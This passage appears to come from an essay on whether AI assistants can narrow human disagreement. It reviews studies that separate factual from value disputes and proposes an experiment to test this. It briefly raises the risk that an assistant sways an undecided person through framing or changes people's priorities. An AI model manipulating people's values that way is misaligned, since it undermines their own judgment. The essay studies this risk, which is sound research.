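Assistance can also help people who haven't made up their minds. The daughter may never have asked herself how many bleeds she would accept to prevent one stroke, and a good question could help her decide. This narrows a real value gap, because she lacked a preference rather than a fact. It also gives the assistant a lot of influence, because her answer may depend on whether the assistant describes the bleeds or the strokes first.

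Public arguments about AI risk suggest that disagreements often depend more on facts and predictions than on values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to compare the reasoning of optimistic and pessimistic guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Differences in values accounted for about 11% of the underlying disagreements over human extinction and 7% of those over jobs. Most of the rest concerned what will happen or what causes what.

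About a third of the disagreements over AI companions were about values, though this debate had far fewer arguments to analyse. Eugenia Kuyda, who is optimistic about companions, argued that they can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman considers human contact better in itself, so a larger trial showing less loneliness would not answer his objection.

These percentages describe what people said, and a language model judged which disagreements were the underlying ones. Nobody tested whether the guests would agree if they shared the same facts. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months. That project also traced the disagreement mainly to predictions and beliefs about causes, but the experts' views hardly converged. Factual disputes can therefore persist, especially when they concern the future, so a dispute's persistence doesn't prove that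 it is about values.

The case that some disagreement will persist is mostly philosophical. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that reasonable people may disagree partly about which facts matter, in which case more facts can't settle the dispute. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues add that several coherent moral views can support opposite positions on the same issue, and that there may be no principled compromise between them.

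The human experiments do not show how much disagreement comes from values. In the deliberative polls that Hewitt's team used, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but it did not shrink after conversations with AI. The remaining gap could reflect values, or it could have persisted because a ten-minute chat did not give people the balanced material and hours with opponents that the polls did. Tessler's participants may have kept their views on Brexit because of their values or because no one offered them new information.

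No published experiment appears to have separated the two directly. Researchers would have to ask people, before and after the assistance, what they think each option would do and, separately, how much they care about each outcome. They could then calculate how much disagreement should remain if everyone accepted the same facts, as in the example of the blood thinner, and compare it with the actual disagreement. If people ended up agreeing more than their stated priorities implied, the assistant would have changed those priorities or persuaded people to act against them.

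An assistant can also be useful without reducing the disagreement. Hohnen-Ford's team has built a prototype that argues against a user's moral position to help the user understand it better, but has not yet tested it on users. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an assistant that suggested messages to one person in a divisive political conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express and argue for their views, but neither changed their position on the policy.
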